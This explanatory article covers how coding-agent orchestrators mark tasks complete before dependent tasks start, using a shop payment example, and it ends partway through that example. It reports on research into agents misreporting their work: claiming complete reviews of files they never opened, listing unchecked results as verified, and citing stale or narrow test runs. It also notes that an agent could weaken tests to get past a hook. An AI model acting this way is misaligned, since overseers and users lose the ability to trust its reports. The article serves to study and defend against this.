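# Verifying agents' work before dependent steps start in coding pipelines

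## How work passes between agents in a coding pipeline

In a multi-agent coding pipeline, several AI agents build or change one piece of software together. A program called an orchestrator assigns each agent its own task and decides which tasks may start. Some tasks can run at the same time, but others need the result of an earlier task, as when one agent writes a function and another writes code that calls it. When the first agent finishes, the orchestrator must decide whether to start the second. It can rely on the first agent's own report or wait for a check of the work.

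According to *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026), OpenAI's Codex runs agents concurrently in isolated copies of a codebase, Anthropic's Claude Code offers agent teams, and Cline keeps tasks and their dependencies on a shared board.

### Agents and orchestrators

A language model only produces text. To let it work on software, a developer wraps it in a program called a harness, which gives it tools for reading files, editing files and running terminal commands. When the model outputs a request for a tool, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. In *How coding agents work*, the developer Simon Willison reduces a coding agent to a language model, a system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not see) and tools in a loop. A simple agent takes only a few dozen lines of code.

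The loop runs until the model answers without requesting a tool. UT Austin's 2026 lecture slides, *Coding agent fundamentals*, divide each step among three layers of software: the model chooses an action, the harness checks it against the rules in force, and the operating system carries it out. So when an agent runs tests, a line such as "2 failed, 14 passed" comes from the test program. The model writes any later claim that the tests pass, and nothing in the loop forces that claim to match the test output.

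An orchestrator coordinates many such loops. Engineers at OpenAI built one, Symphony, after finding that most people could manage only three to five agent sessions before switching between them became painful. *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026) describes how Symphony watches a project's task board and gives every open ticket its own agent and workspace. An orchestrator can also be partly a language model. In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, Geng and Neubig (2026) built a system in which a manager agent splits up a job and delegates the pieces to "engineer" agents.

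### Commits, tests and continuous integration

Agents share their work much as human programmers do, through a version control system, usually Git. Git's glossary defines a commit as a snapshot of the project's state, stored in the project's history. Git names each stored object by a 40-character hash of its contents, so a name can refer to only one version. A branch is a line of development, and merging brings the contents of one branch into another. Most teams treat one branch, "main", as the current state of the product. Edits that an agent has not committed are not part of any snapshot, although the agent can still run tests on them.

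Each of Geng and Neubig's engineer agents works in its own worktree, a separate checked-out directory, so that parallel edits do not overwrite one another. An engineer agent reports completion by making a commit, which the manager then tries to merge into main.

An automated test is code that runs part of the software and compares what happens with what should happen. A test for a payment function might charge a dummy card and check the amount that arrives at the bank's test server. A project's tests together form its test suite. In *Continuous Integration*, Martin Fowler (2024) imagines an imp that can alter the product's code but not its tests. By his standard, a suite is good if at least one test fails whenever the imp does damage. One failing test is enough to fail the build. Fowler grants that no real suite finds everything, but argues that imperfect tests are still worth having if they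 run often.

Continuous integration (CI) originally meant a practice in which every programmer merges into main at least daily and an automated build checks each merge. The term now also refers to the service that runs the checks, which is what it means here. When the service detects a new commit, it copies the code to a separate machine, builds it there and runs the tests. On GitHub, the results then appear in the pull request, which is a proposal to merge a branch.

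Fowler shows why all this is needed by describing how he adds a small feature. He finishes his change, pulls in his colleagues' latest commits, and a test that had passed now fails. A colleague has moved part of a function's logic into the code that calls it. The colleague corrected every caller in main, but could not see the new call Fowler was still writing on his own machine. Fowler makes the same correction to his call and pushes to main. He considers the work finished only after the CI service has built the result, because a build that works on one machine occasionally fails on another.

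### The task graph

An orchestrator needs a record of which tasks depend on which, usually a graph with tasks as nodes and dependencies as arrows. In *SPOQ* (Carbowitz and Kumar, 2026), an arrow from one task to another means that the first must be complete before the second can begin. The arrows may not form a cycle, because two tasks that each waited for the other would never start. In one case from Symphony, the OpenAI team marked an upgrade of React, a library for building web interfaces, as blocked on a migration to Vite, a build tool, and the agents began the upgrade only after the migration was complete.

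Geng and Neubig state the rule for starting a task formally. In slightly simpler notation than theirs, let $P(v)$ be the set of tasks that task $v$ depends on, and $\mathcal{C}_t$ the set of tasks that count as complete at round $t$. Then $v$ is ready at round $t$ exactly when every task in the first set is also in the second:

$$P(v) \subseteq \mathcal{C}_t$$

The only difficult part of the formula is deciding which tasks belong in $\mathcal{C}_t$. In Geng and Neubig's system, a task enters the set only after the manager has merged its code into main. Other orchestrators use different criteria, and the formula can be applied with any of them, even a bad one.

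Each task also has a state. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for Claude Code's agent teams, lists three: pending, in progress and completed. A blocked task is a pending one with an unfinished dependency, and no agent can claim it until that dependency is complete.

The critical path is the chain of dependent tasks that takes the longest time, and the project cannot finish faster than that chain allows, however many agents are added. Any wait along it, including for a check, delays the whole project by the same amount. This is the main reason the designer of an orchestrator might be tempted to release tasks early.

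When a task starts, its agent receives a handoff, which consists of the output of earlier tasks and any report about that output. In SPOQ, a worker agent gets its own task description, some context about the larger goal, the outputs of the completed dependencies and, if an earlier attempt failed review, the reviewer's feedback. It lacks the experience of having done the earlier work. A new member of a Claude Code team likewise starts without the lead agent's conversation history. The receiving agent can read and run the code it inherits, but if it does neither, it has only the report to rely on.

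A gate is a point in the pipeline that work may pass only if a stated condition holds. Carbowitz and Kumar place one gate before coding, which scores the plan on ten metrics, and another after it, which scores the code on ten more. Each has a threshold of 95%. A gate's condition can also be very weak. For example, a rule that releases task B when task A's status field reads "completed" is a gate, but it is only as reliable as whatever set that status.

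### A worked example: from dollars to cents

Suppose an online shop has a payment function that takes an amount in dollars, so calling it with 20 charges a customer 20 dollars. To avoid rounding errors, the developers want the function to take whole cents instead, so the same charge will need 2000. They divide the job into four tasks.

| Task | Work | Depends on | State at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
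| A | Change the payment function to take cents instead of dollars | – | In progress |
| B | Update the checkout service, which calls the function | A | Blocked |
| C | Write a refund job that also calls the function | A | Blocked |
| D | Release all three | A, B, C | Blocked |

Agent A works for a while, makes a commit and reports: "done, tests pass".

If the report is right, agents B and C can write code that passes 2000 for a charge or refund of 20 dollars. But if agent A renamed the parameter and rewrote the documentation while the function still treats the number as dollars, the updated checkout service will charge 2,000 dollars for a 20-dollar purchase, and the refund job will pay out a hundred times what the shop owes. The code will still compile, because 20 and 2000 are both valid numbers.

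Even if task A is done correctly, the old checkout code still passes 20 to a function that now takes cents, so it charges the customer 20 cents until task B repairs it. AI Engineer's *AI Coding Agents*, a guide from a conference organizer, notes that changing a function's contract can require changes to its callers and tests, and that workers still depend on a shared decision even when each has separate files. So the shop's full test suite might well fail after a correct task A, while the payment function's own tests pass. Agent A did not report which of these it ran.

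### What "done" can mean

"Done" in agent A's report could refer to any of four events, and an orchestrator could use any of them as the trigger to release tasks B and C.

An orchestrator can directly observe that an agent has stopped, because the process ends or the model stops requesting tools, but this shows very little about the work. The Symphony specification states that "a successful worker exit does not mean the issue is done forever." According to Anthropic's manual, members of a team may stop after hitting an error, and the lead agent sometimes decides the team has finished while tasks remain.

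An agent makes a completion claim when it states that its work is right. In an example from Anthropic's documentation of the agent loop, an agent repairs a login module, reruns the tests and sees all three pass. It then takes one more turn to write that it has fixed the bug and that the tests pass. If the user had capped the run one turn earlier, the harness would have ended it with an error code and no final message, so there would have been no completion claim even though the repair and the test run were identical.

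An agent may also report success without testing its work. The UT Austin slides cite an experiment by LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents. Its standard agent would write a solution, reread the code, decide that it looked fine and stop. LangChain kept the model fixed and changed the harness, which raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, from 52.8 to 66.5. The largest single gain came from requiring the agent to run checks, instead of only rereading its code, before declaring itself finished.

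The third possibility is that a check passed, meaning a program ran the tests and they succeeded. This is better evidence because it comes from executing the code, but it is narrow. According to the AI Engineer guide, a passing run supports the claim that those assertions held in that execution, and leaves unresolved any requirement they did not exercise. A test that sends 2000 to the payment function and checks for a charge of 20 dollars would settle the question of units. A test that only checks for a reply without an error message would pass before the change, after it, and after a botched version of it. And if agent A misunderstood the task and based both the function and its tests on that misunderstanding, the tests will pass even though the function is wrong.

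Finally, someone may have accepted the result. In GitHub's *Continuous integration*, this comes after testing, and a change is ready for a colleague to review or merge once all the CI tests pass. Symphony's runs may also end in a state called "Human Review" instead of "Done". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared passing with acceptance in *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents repair real software and tests check the repairs. METR found that the projects' maintainers would decline to merge roughly half of the repairs that had passed the tests, even after it adjusted for noise in the maintainers' decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to the second half of 2025 and could not revise their work after feedback, so the share may be quite different for current agents in a normal review process.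 The finding is still good evidence that maintainers look for things that tests do not measure.

In the talk *What Does Done Even Mean?*, Dotta (2026), the creator of the orchestration platform Paperclip, divides "done" into six levels of assurance, the last of which is that the result survives actual use. Dotta also gives a good reason not to require the strongest level for every task. Agents produce work faster than people can inspect it, so requiring a human signature on every task creates a backlog that nobody can clear, and people start signing without checking.

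Moving task A to "completed" releases tasks B and C, so choosing which of the four events should trigger that move means weighing assurance against time and effort. Stopping and claiming require no extra work and are available at once. A check requires a test run, and someone has to decide beforehand which tests count. Acceptance may take hours of a person's attention while two agents sit idle. The message "done, tests pass" gives the orchestrator agent A's claim about a check, but not the check's result.

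## What makes an orchestrator mark a task complete

When an agent reports that its task is done and the tests pass, dependent tasks stay blocked until that task is marked "completed". The orchestrator's designer decides who can mark it completed and what must happen first. In Claude Code's agent teams, the agent that did the work marks the task completed, and no check is required unless the user adds one.

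### From "in progress" to "completed" in Claude Code

The agents on a team, called teammates, share a task list stored on the user's machine and change a task's status with a tool called TaskUpdate. According to Anthropic, Claude marks an item completed "when the task finishes successfully", and the model that did the work also judges whether it succeeded.

In the shop example, agent A would call TaskUpdate with the status "completed". Claude Code then unblocks tasks B and C without any action from the user, as Anthropic notes in its manual for agent teams. The lead agent can assign these tasks, or an idle teammate can claim one. A file lock stops two teammates from claiming the same task at once. Task B can therefore start right after agent A reports its task complete, when Claude Code has checked only a status field.

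The manual's list of known limitations warns that task status can lag. Teammates sometimes finish a task without marking it completed, which leaves its dependents blocked. Anthropic advises the user to check whether the work is done, then correct the status by hand or have the lead nudge the teammate. The list doesn't mention the opposite error, in which an agent marks a task completed although the work is unfinished or wrong. That error is harder to notice because the project keeps moving instead of stalling, and the shop's owners might first hear of it from an overcharged customer.

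Many current teams do not have the shared list. In Claude Code version 2.1.233, Anthropic removed the task tools by default from Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models. *Claude Code v2.1.233 Major Update* (Ishikawa, 2026) dates the release to 14 August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, these models keep track of multi-step work without a written checklist, and the tools take up space in the model's input. Ishikawa reports that the cost of one task fell from 40.5 to 32.3 cents once the agent no longer made ten tool calls to register and update items. Users can switch the tools back on, and background sessions and the web version still have them on every model.

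Without the task-list tools, teammates coordinate by message. When a teammate stops, Claude Code sends its final answer to the lead, which is also a language model and must judge from that text whether a dependent task can start. Because there is no task list to check, a program can't stop a teammate from claiming that task too early.

### The TaskCompleted hook

Anthropic's Claude Code lets users add a test through the TaskCompleted hook. A hook is a command that the user sets Claude Code to run automatically at a certain point in a session. Without a TaskCompleted hook, Claude Code runs no test of its own before it unblocks the dependent tasks, and any testing is up to the agents.

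According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, the TaskCompleted hook fires when an agent marks a task completed through TaskUpdate, or when a teammate ends its turn with tasks still in progress. A teammate can therefore trigger the hook by stopping, without claiming to have finished a task. Anthropic describes both triggers as moments when a task is being marked completed, which seems inconsistent with its warning that teammates sometimes fail to mark finished tasks as completed.

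The hook's exit code, a number that every program returns when it ends, determines what Claude Code does next. If the script prints no further instructions, the outcomes are as follows.

| What the hook does | What happens to the task |
|---|---|
| Exits with code 0 | Completion goes ahead |
| Exits with code 2 | The task stays open, and the agent receives the script's error text |
| Exits with code 1 or any other number | Completion goes ahead |
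| Runs past its time limit | Completion goes ahead |
| Cannot start, for example because of a typo in its path | Completion goes ahead |

Test programs usually follow the convention of exiting with code 1 on failure, so a hook that runs only `npm test` would not block completion when the tests fail. Anthropic's sample script avoids this problem by running `npm test` itself and, if the command fails, exiting with code 2, which blocks completion. The agent then gets a message telling it to fix the failing tests and continues working.

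For most hooks, the user can set onFailure so that a crash or timeout blocks the action, but the option has no effect on TaskCompleted. Anthropic's reason is that blocking sends the agent back to work, and the agent cannot repair a hook that will not run. This is a fair reason for not sending the agent back, but a weak one for starting the tasks that depend on task A, since Claude Code could leave task A open and alert the user. Currently, one mistyped path disables the check for every task, and tasks B and C start as though task A had passed.

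The sample script could cause a different problem in the shop, a deadlock between tasks A and B. It runs the project's whole test suite, and TaskCompleted hooks fire for every task and can't be limited to certain ones. The full suite may well fail even after a correct task A, and the hook would then keep task A open until someone repaired the checkout service. That repair is task B, which can't start until task A is complete. Agent A could break the deadlock by doing task B itself or by weakening the tests.

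A better script would choose tests to suit the task. Claude Code passes the script the task's identifier and title, and sometimes a description, but no list of required tests, so the user has to supply that list separately. An exit code of 0 also doesn't indicate which tests ran or which version of the code they ran on.

### Coordination contracts and verification contracts

In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, a January paper mainly about human reviewers who must approve more changes than they can understand, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) distinguish coordination contracts from verification contracts. An orchestrator with a coordination contract ensures that an agent followed the prescribed procedure and reached a declared end state. A verification contract would establish something about the output, such as that it is correct or sufficient. They hold that typical orchestrators implement only the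 coordination contract. They do not consider this a defect, since running a process and judging its results are separate jobs. The failure comes when people treat the end of the process as proof that the output is correct or sufficient.

In Claude Code, a teammate can follow the plan approval procedure in full without anyone assessing its plan. A teammate assigned to plan before coding sends the lead a request for approval, and according to Anthropic, Claude Code approves the plan as soon as the request arrives, without the lead reviewing it. A TaskCompleted hook that runs tests adds some verification, but only of what its script checks.

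Romanchuk and Bondar illustrate the distinction with two short pieces of code. One decides whether an agent's session is complete, and it amounts to this condition:

$$(\text{output contains "COMPLETE"}) \;\land\; (\text{open tasks} = 0) \;\land\; (\text{confirmations} \geq 2)$$

The orchestrator's completion check requires that the agent has written the word COMPLETE, that no tasks remain open, and that the declaration has held for at least two rounds. The check does not compile the agent's program, run a test or compare the output with the specification. The two-round requirement catches an agent that writes the word by accident or withdraws it a round later. But if agent A is wrong that the payment function now takes cents, it will probably repeat the mistake in the next round, so the second confirmation adds almost no evidence.

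The other fragment represents a later step in the pipeline, which receives the agent's report as text. Its only test, `"tests: pass" in payload`, is true if that phrase occurs anywhere in the report. Romanchuk and Bondar call this format validation, as opposed to content verification. An agent can write the phrase whether or not it ran the tests, and the check passes either way.

A phrase search can give the wrong result even when the agent's report is honest. "Expected tests: pass, but 2 failed" counts as a pass because it contains the phrase. Agent A's message, "done, tests pass", makes the required claim but counts as a failure because it lacks the colon. A status field that accepts only "pass" or "fail" would prevent these errors, but the main problem would remain as long as the agent fills in the field. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that any mechanism that turns an agent's claim into a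 verification signal without independently running the check has this weakness, however well it is implemented.

Romanchuk and Bondar wrote both fragments as schematic illustrations, not as excerpts from a production system, and they did not measure how common such code is or how often it lets faulty work through. They name one open-source program, Ralph Orchestrator, as an example of the coordination-centred design.

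### Symphony and Bernstein

OpenAI's Symphony mostly lets the team that uses it decide what makes a task complete. Its workflow is based on the ticket statuses in Linear, a task manager for software teams. According to Daniel Vaughan's *OpenAI Symphony* (2026), Symphony fetches the active tickets at each polling interval and skips those that an agent has already claimed or that have open dependencies. It sorts the rest by priority, then by age, and starts agents on them up to a fixed limit.

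The coding agent typically changes the ticket's status itself, so Symphony's strictness depends on the team's rules about who may close a ticket. If only a person may close task A, then B and C wait until someone accepts the work. If the agent working on A may close it, B and C can start once that agent says A is done, even if no one has checked the work.

Bernstein, another orchestrator, checks output by default. Its *Quality Pipeline* describes a component called the janitor, which runs whenever an agent finishes a task. The janitor checks the task's "completion signals", which can require that a certain file exists, that it contains certain text, or that a given test command exits with code 0. Bernstein also runs gates on the changes, and a failure at any required gate blocks the merge. When the janitor finds a failure, Bernstein can retry the task with a more capable model.

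An agent's claim that it has finished is therefore not enough to get its work merged. By default, Bernstein runs a linter, which looks for suspicious patterns in code without running it, and scans for personal data and data leaks. The gate that runs the project's tests is off until the user enables it, and even then it runs only if a Python file has changed. With the default gates and a completion signal that checks only whether the file exists, a payment function that still charges in dollars would probably pass. To catch the error, task A would need a test command attached to it and a test that checks the amount charged.

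Bernstein also scans the last 2,000 characters of the agent's output for signs of trouble, such as "I'm not sure" or "partial implementation", and sends the task to a stronger model if it finds any. This is a much safer use of status text than searching for "tests: pass". Unfounded doubt only causes an unnecessary retry, and if the agent expresses no doubt, its work still has to pass the janitor and the gates.

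### When the blocking itself fails

A gate on task A protects dependent tasks only if the orchestrator holds them back until A passes. Some programs check whether a task is blocked each time someone asks. According to Docker's documentation, Docker Agent's tasks tool reports a task as blocked if any of its dependencies is not done.

Other orchestrators store "blocked" as a state and update it when a dependency changes. In an example from d0labs, which publishes an orchestrator of this type, task 1 is complete and the program looks up tasks 3, 4 and 7, which depend on it. Task 3 becomes ready because the other task it needs, task 2, is also done, and task 7 becomes ready because it needed only task 1. Task 4 stays blocked because it also needs task 5, which is not done.

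A stored state goes out of date if a change fails to trigger the update. NeoKai, a program that runs agents on dependent tasks, had several such bugs in May 2026. The developers' descriptions of the fixes appear on Coveralls (2026), a service that tracks test coverage. One bug arose when a run stalled during a restart. NeoKai marked the stalled task as blocked, then every task waiting for it. Those tasks never started, even after the stalled one recovered and finished. The bug wasted time but did not cause any task to start too early.

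A bug that NeoKai's developers fixed on 12 May was more dangerous. As Coveralls records, a user or agent could add a dependency to a task already in progress, and NeoKai would not check the task again. In the shop, this could happen if the shop's developers forgot at first that the refund job depends on task A. Agent C starts immediately and writes code that passes dollars. Someone then corrects the task graph by adding the missing arrow, but agent C keeps writing code for the old function. In the readiness rule, $P(v) \subseteq \mathcal{C}_t$, the set $P(v)$ has grown, but NeoKai has not evaluated the condition again. Even if a verifier then tests task A carefully, the result comes too late to delay the start of task C.

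NeoKai's developers added the missing check, which marks such a task as blocked, and a step that reactivates blocked tasks once their dependencies are complete. They first attached the reactivation step to a function that never ran on completion, and moved it after a colleague's review. On 23 May, according to Coveralls, they made a further change so that adding a dependency to a task would also stop the agents working on it. Until then, an agent could keep working on a task that NeoKai had marked as blocked.

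## How often an agent's report of success is wrong

If an orchestrator accepts an agent's report of success without checking it, a wrong report lets dependent tasks start. Estimates of how often these reports are wrong range from under 2% to more than a third, largely because researchers count different things.

The highest of these estimates from everyday work comes from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026). They compared the claims in 435 work reports with the agent's own record of commands and output. The reports came from SWE-chat, a public collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents. In 162 reports (37.24%), at least one claim was false or went further than the record supported.

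Many such errors would not harm a dependent task. In one conversation, an agent added four to-do files to an existing six and reported that there were now 14. All the files were there, and only the count was wrong. Yang and colleagues do not break down the 37.24% by how much the errors mattered, so it is best read as an upper limit on the share of reports that would wrongly let a dependent task start.

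*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers the same collection and finds that 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions contain severe "overselling", where the agent made its work look more complete or better tested than it was. Overselling counted as severe only if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting untested code into production. An agent that honestly misread a test summary was not counted. Because an honest misreading also releases tasks B and C, 1.8% underestimates how often an orchestrator would receive a false report of success.

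*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes small repositories that each contain a proper solution and a shortcut that only looks finished. In 12 runs each, most of the 14 agent configurations never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut. This is reassuring, but the sample is small. A configuration that misreported a fifth of its jobs would still have about a 7% chance of misreporting none in 12 runs.

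### Four causes of a wrong report

If an agent's work is faulty even though it reported that the tests pass, the tests probably never ran, ran before the last edit, or were too narrow, or the agent misread their output. Any of these can happen without intent to deceive.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* includes a mild case of an agent reporting a check that never ran. A user complained that a "Memories" link was missing from a dashboard. The agent deployed a fix and successfully tested several related functions. When it requested the dashboard page, the server redirected it to a sign-in screen, so it never saw whether the link was there. It still listed the link under "Verified working". The agent could reasonably expect the link to appear, because it had added the link to the page and the deployment had succeeded, but it reported this expectation as a test result.

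Agents rarely skip testing altogether. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports that agents ran some kind of test in 99.7% of requests, and the repository's own test suite in 85.0%. In 61.3%, the last test run passed and the agent then claimed success. So an agent that reports "tests pass" has usually run a test. However, the paper counts any short Python script of assertions as a test, and "tests pass" may refer only to such a script.

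A check can also run on the wrong version. In a case from Yang and colleagues, an agent pushed a fix and reported production "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result came from an older commit, and the new build had not started. In the shop, agent A might run the payment tests, see them pass, and then reintroduce dollars while tidying up the function. Its report of the test run would be accurate, but agents B and C would receive untested code.

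The too-narrow check is probably the most common of the four. One agent in Yang and colleagues' collection rebuilt a plugin that had been hanging at startup. It tested the plugin with a mock client, a stand-in for the real program, and initialization took 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that the plugin should now start normally, but it still hung when the user tried it.

Sometimes a wider set of tests would not have helped either. Another agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the main repository, but the pull request it was supposed to update tracked a branch in a contributor's fork, so the pull request didn't receive the changes, even if the code was correct.

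One agent misread the output of Biome, a tool that checks the formatting and style of code. The agent filtered the output for lines containing "Checked", which left one line with the number of files and "No fixes applied." It reported "All clean", but Biome can print that line even when it has found errors, and a later run did find a formatting error.

Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Their categories only partly match the four causes above. In 69.3% of the claims, the agent overstated what its work had achieved, often after real edits and passing checks. It misreported the outcome of a check in 6.2% and credited a result to the wrong version in 3.5%. These shares cover only errors that users noticed, and a stale test result is hard to spot from a conversation, so the true share of version errors may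 well be higher.

### What a passing self-check is worth

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents' own tests separate good work from bad. It covers ten models on TerminalBench 2.1, a newer version of the benchmark that LangChain used. Each model attempted every task three times, using the same simple harness, which does not instruct the model to test anything.

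For each run, three language models read the transcript and marked the point at which the agent first had a complete solution it could have submitted. Luo and colleagues then replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and graded the result with the benchmark's official tests. This let them compare the agent's first round of checks with the actual state of the work at that point. The replay gave a usable grade in 98% of the cases they tried.

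One of the tasks was to complete a proof in Coq, a language for computer-checked mathematics. An agent wrote a full proof, but the compiler rejected one step. The agent corrected that step, and the proof compiled. This is close to the best case for self-checking, because the compiler tests nearly everything the task requires. Most tasks have no such tool, so the agent must decide for itself what to test.

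Averaged over the ten models, the results were as follows.

| Measure | Average |
|---|---|
| Agent checked its first complete solution | 99.53% |
| Checks exposed an error, when the solution was wrong | 61.43% |
| Agent ended with a correct solution, when its checks had exposed a real error | 49.36% |
| Checks found no error, when the solution was correct | 90.25% |
| Solution was wrong, when the checks showed an error | 92.65% |
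| Solution was correct, when the checks found no error | 51.52% |

A failed self-check is strong evidence that something is wrong, but a solution that passes is still about as likely to be wrong as right. Out of 100 wrong solutions, the agents' checks exposed about 61, and the agents repaired about 30 of those.

The 61.43% may make the agents look slightly better than they are. Luo and colleagues counted an error as exposed whenever the output visibly contradicted the task, whether or not the agent noticed, so some of the failed repairs could be cases where the agent misread the output.

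The 51.52% describes the first check of the first complete solution, so it is not the share of final reports that were right. The agents often kept working after that, and the share of correct solutions rose from 31.93% at that point to 57.34% at the end of the run. Luo and colleagues did not record what the agents claimed when they finished. The transcript labels are also imperfect. On 20 hand-checked transcripts, the three labeling models got between 77% and 87% right, although a majority vote among them probably did better.

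*FeatureArc* (2026) reports even less encouraging results. In this benchmark, agents add features to a program in stages, and hidden tests grade each stage. When an agent's last self-test passed, its work passed the hidden tests 52.9% of the time, compared with 47.9% when the last self-test failed. The comparison covers only groups of runs on the same task and stage that included both outcomes. This removes any advantage that passing self-tests get from being more common on easy tasks, which may partly explain the small gap.

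### How the value of a pass depends on the agent

The figure of 51.52% depends on how good the agents' solutions were before they checked them. Let $p$ be the share of solutions that are correct beforehand. Correct solutions pass the agent's check 90.25% of the time. Wrong ones pass 38.57% of the time, which is what remains after the 61.43% that the checks expose (this treats the very few inconclusive checks as passes). Bayes' rule then gives the share of passing solutions that are correct:

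$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.9025\,p}{0.9025\,p + 0.3857\,(1-p)}$$

Suppose the agents produce 1,000 first solutions. At the average rate of 31.93%, 319 are correct and 681 are wrong. About 288 of the correct ones and 263 of the wrong ones pass, so 52% of the 551 passing solutions are correct. Luo and colleagues' figure is slightly lower because they calculated it for each model and then averaged the results.

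If $p$ changes while the check stays the same, a pass can mean almost anything:

| Correct before the check | Correct after a pass |
|---|---|
| 10% | 21% |
| 32% | 52% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 80% | 90% |
| 95% | 98% |

The individual models show the same effect. Only 12% of first solutions from Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, were correct, compared with 49% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Qwen's checks caught 70% of wrong solutions, while Opus's caught 58%. Yet 30% of the solutions Qwen passed were correct, compared with 67% for Opus.

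FeatureArc shows a similar pattern within a project. When the agent's work at one stage passed the hidden tests, 28.7% of its passing self-tests at the next stage were false passes. When the work failed the hidden tests, 75.5% were. An orchestrator that trusts every passing self-test equally will therefore be misled more often after a failed stage.

The 80% row is the relevant one for current agents on routine tasks. It assumes that better agents' checks catch the same share of errors, but they may catch fewer. In Luo and colleagues' study, the four models with the best first solutions exposed 49% to 58% of their wrong solutions, while the six weaker models exposed 63% to 72%. Stronger models' errors may be subtler. Even if half of all wrong solutions passed, the figure in the 80% row would fall only from 90% to 88%.

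To make up for unreliable work, a check would have to be much stricter than these agents' own. By the same formula, a pass from their checks multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by 0.9025/0.3857, or about 2.3. Getting from 32% correct beforehand to 95% after a pass would require multiplying the odds by about 40. A check that still passed about 90% of correct solutions could then let through only about 2% of wrong ones, compared with 39% for the agents' own checks.

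### Reviews that agents reported but did not finish

An agent's report can also misstate what the agent did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied this with OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review jobs. Three involve code: a security audit of a billing service, a review of infrastructure settings, and a decision on whether a payments service is ready to ship. The other two ask the agent to plan a team's work from its backlog and to vet a collection of mathematical proofs. False claims are easy to detect in file reviews because the transcript shows which files the agent opened.

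Twelve models did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews. Every set of files fit in the model's input. The standard for counting a file as read was very lenient, since one line found in no other file was enough. Even so, the agents left at least one file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs.

Of these incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading. The agent falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8% and didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%, although the prompt had asked it to report how it scoped its review. The misleading share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Among the Anthropic and OpenAI models, the more capable ones did not have lower rates of misleading reviews.

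Smyth and colleagues also planted one to four defects in each set of files and counted how many each agent failed to report.

| What the agent did | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and did not mention it | 42.0% |
| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 58.2% |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. The figures combine jobs of unequal difficulty, so unread files may not account for the whole difference. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed the most defects, but an orchestrator or person who reads that admission has a reason to hold back the next task.

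In a separate experiment of 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited the use of subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent starts and directs. They tested three models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. Requiring subagents raised the share of complete reviews. Among reviews that were still incomplete, however, the share with misleading reports rose for the Anthropic models and stayed at or near 100% for the OpenAI models. This is a problem for pipelines in which a manager agent summarizes other agents' work, because the summary can hide gaps that the manager never looked for. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for Opus 5, which Smyth and colleagues quote, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

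Smyth and colleagues suspect that models learn to give misleading reports because the graders used in training cannot tell finished work from a convincing account of it. Their experiments do not test this explanation. The researchers note that OpenAI blamed similar false claims by an earlier model, o3, on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and responded by rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading.

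These percentages cover claims about file review and should not be read as rates of false test claims. Opening every file in a large folder is tedious, while running a test suite usually takes one command and gives a clear result, and agents nearly always run something. Smyth and colleagues also designed the jobs to demand thoroughness, after finding that simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behavior. The file review results do show that an agent's final message can contradict a record that the agent can access. Among claims about code, the closest parallels are claims of coverage, such as "I ran the whole suite" or "I updated every caller". The shop needs the second claim to be true before task D releases the new payment function.

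### What the developers' own figures show

AI companies publish a system card with most major models, which describes how they tested the model and what they found. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models include scores for false completion claims, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors the company found in coding work.

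Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, cited by Digital Applied (2026), reports that Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its code in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. This improvement doesn't carry over to every kind of work. On OverclaimBench, Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 73.6% of the reviews it left incomplete. The card also covers 886 real sessions in which Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5. According to the summary in *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), the model sometimes skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

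Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2. Its developer guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, gives no rate of false reports, but it warns that on long tasks the model sometimes ends its turn before the work is done, closing with a list of what remains or an offer to continue. This happens more often at the low and medium effort settings, which limit how much the model thinks. A person reading such a message would know that the task is unfinished, but an orchestrator that treats the end of a turn as completion would start the dependent tasks anyway.

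## How a faulty handoff spreads to later tasks

A false report of success lets dependent tasks start, and their agents may write code that relies on the fault. If they do, repairing the first task is no longer enough, because the later code needs repair too.

### The shop when task A is wrong

Suppose agent A changes the payment function's documentation from dollars to cents, but the function still takes dollars, and the orchestrator starts tasks B and C anyway.

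Agent B may believe the documentation. It changes the checkout service to pass 2000 for a 20-dollar purchase, then tests the service with a mock in place of the payment function. The test confirms that the service passes 2000, but the real function would charge 2,000 dollars.

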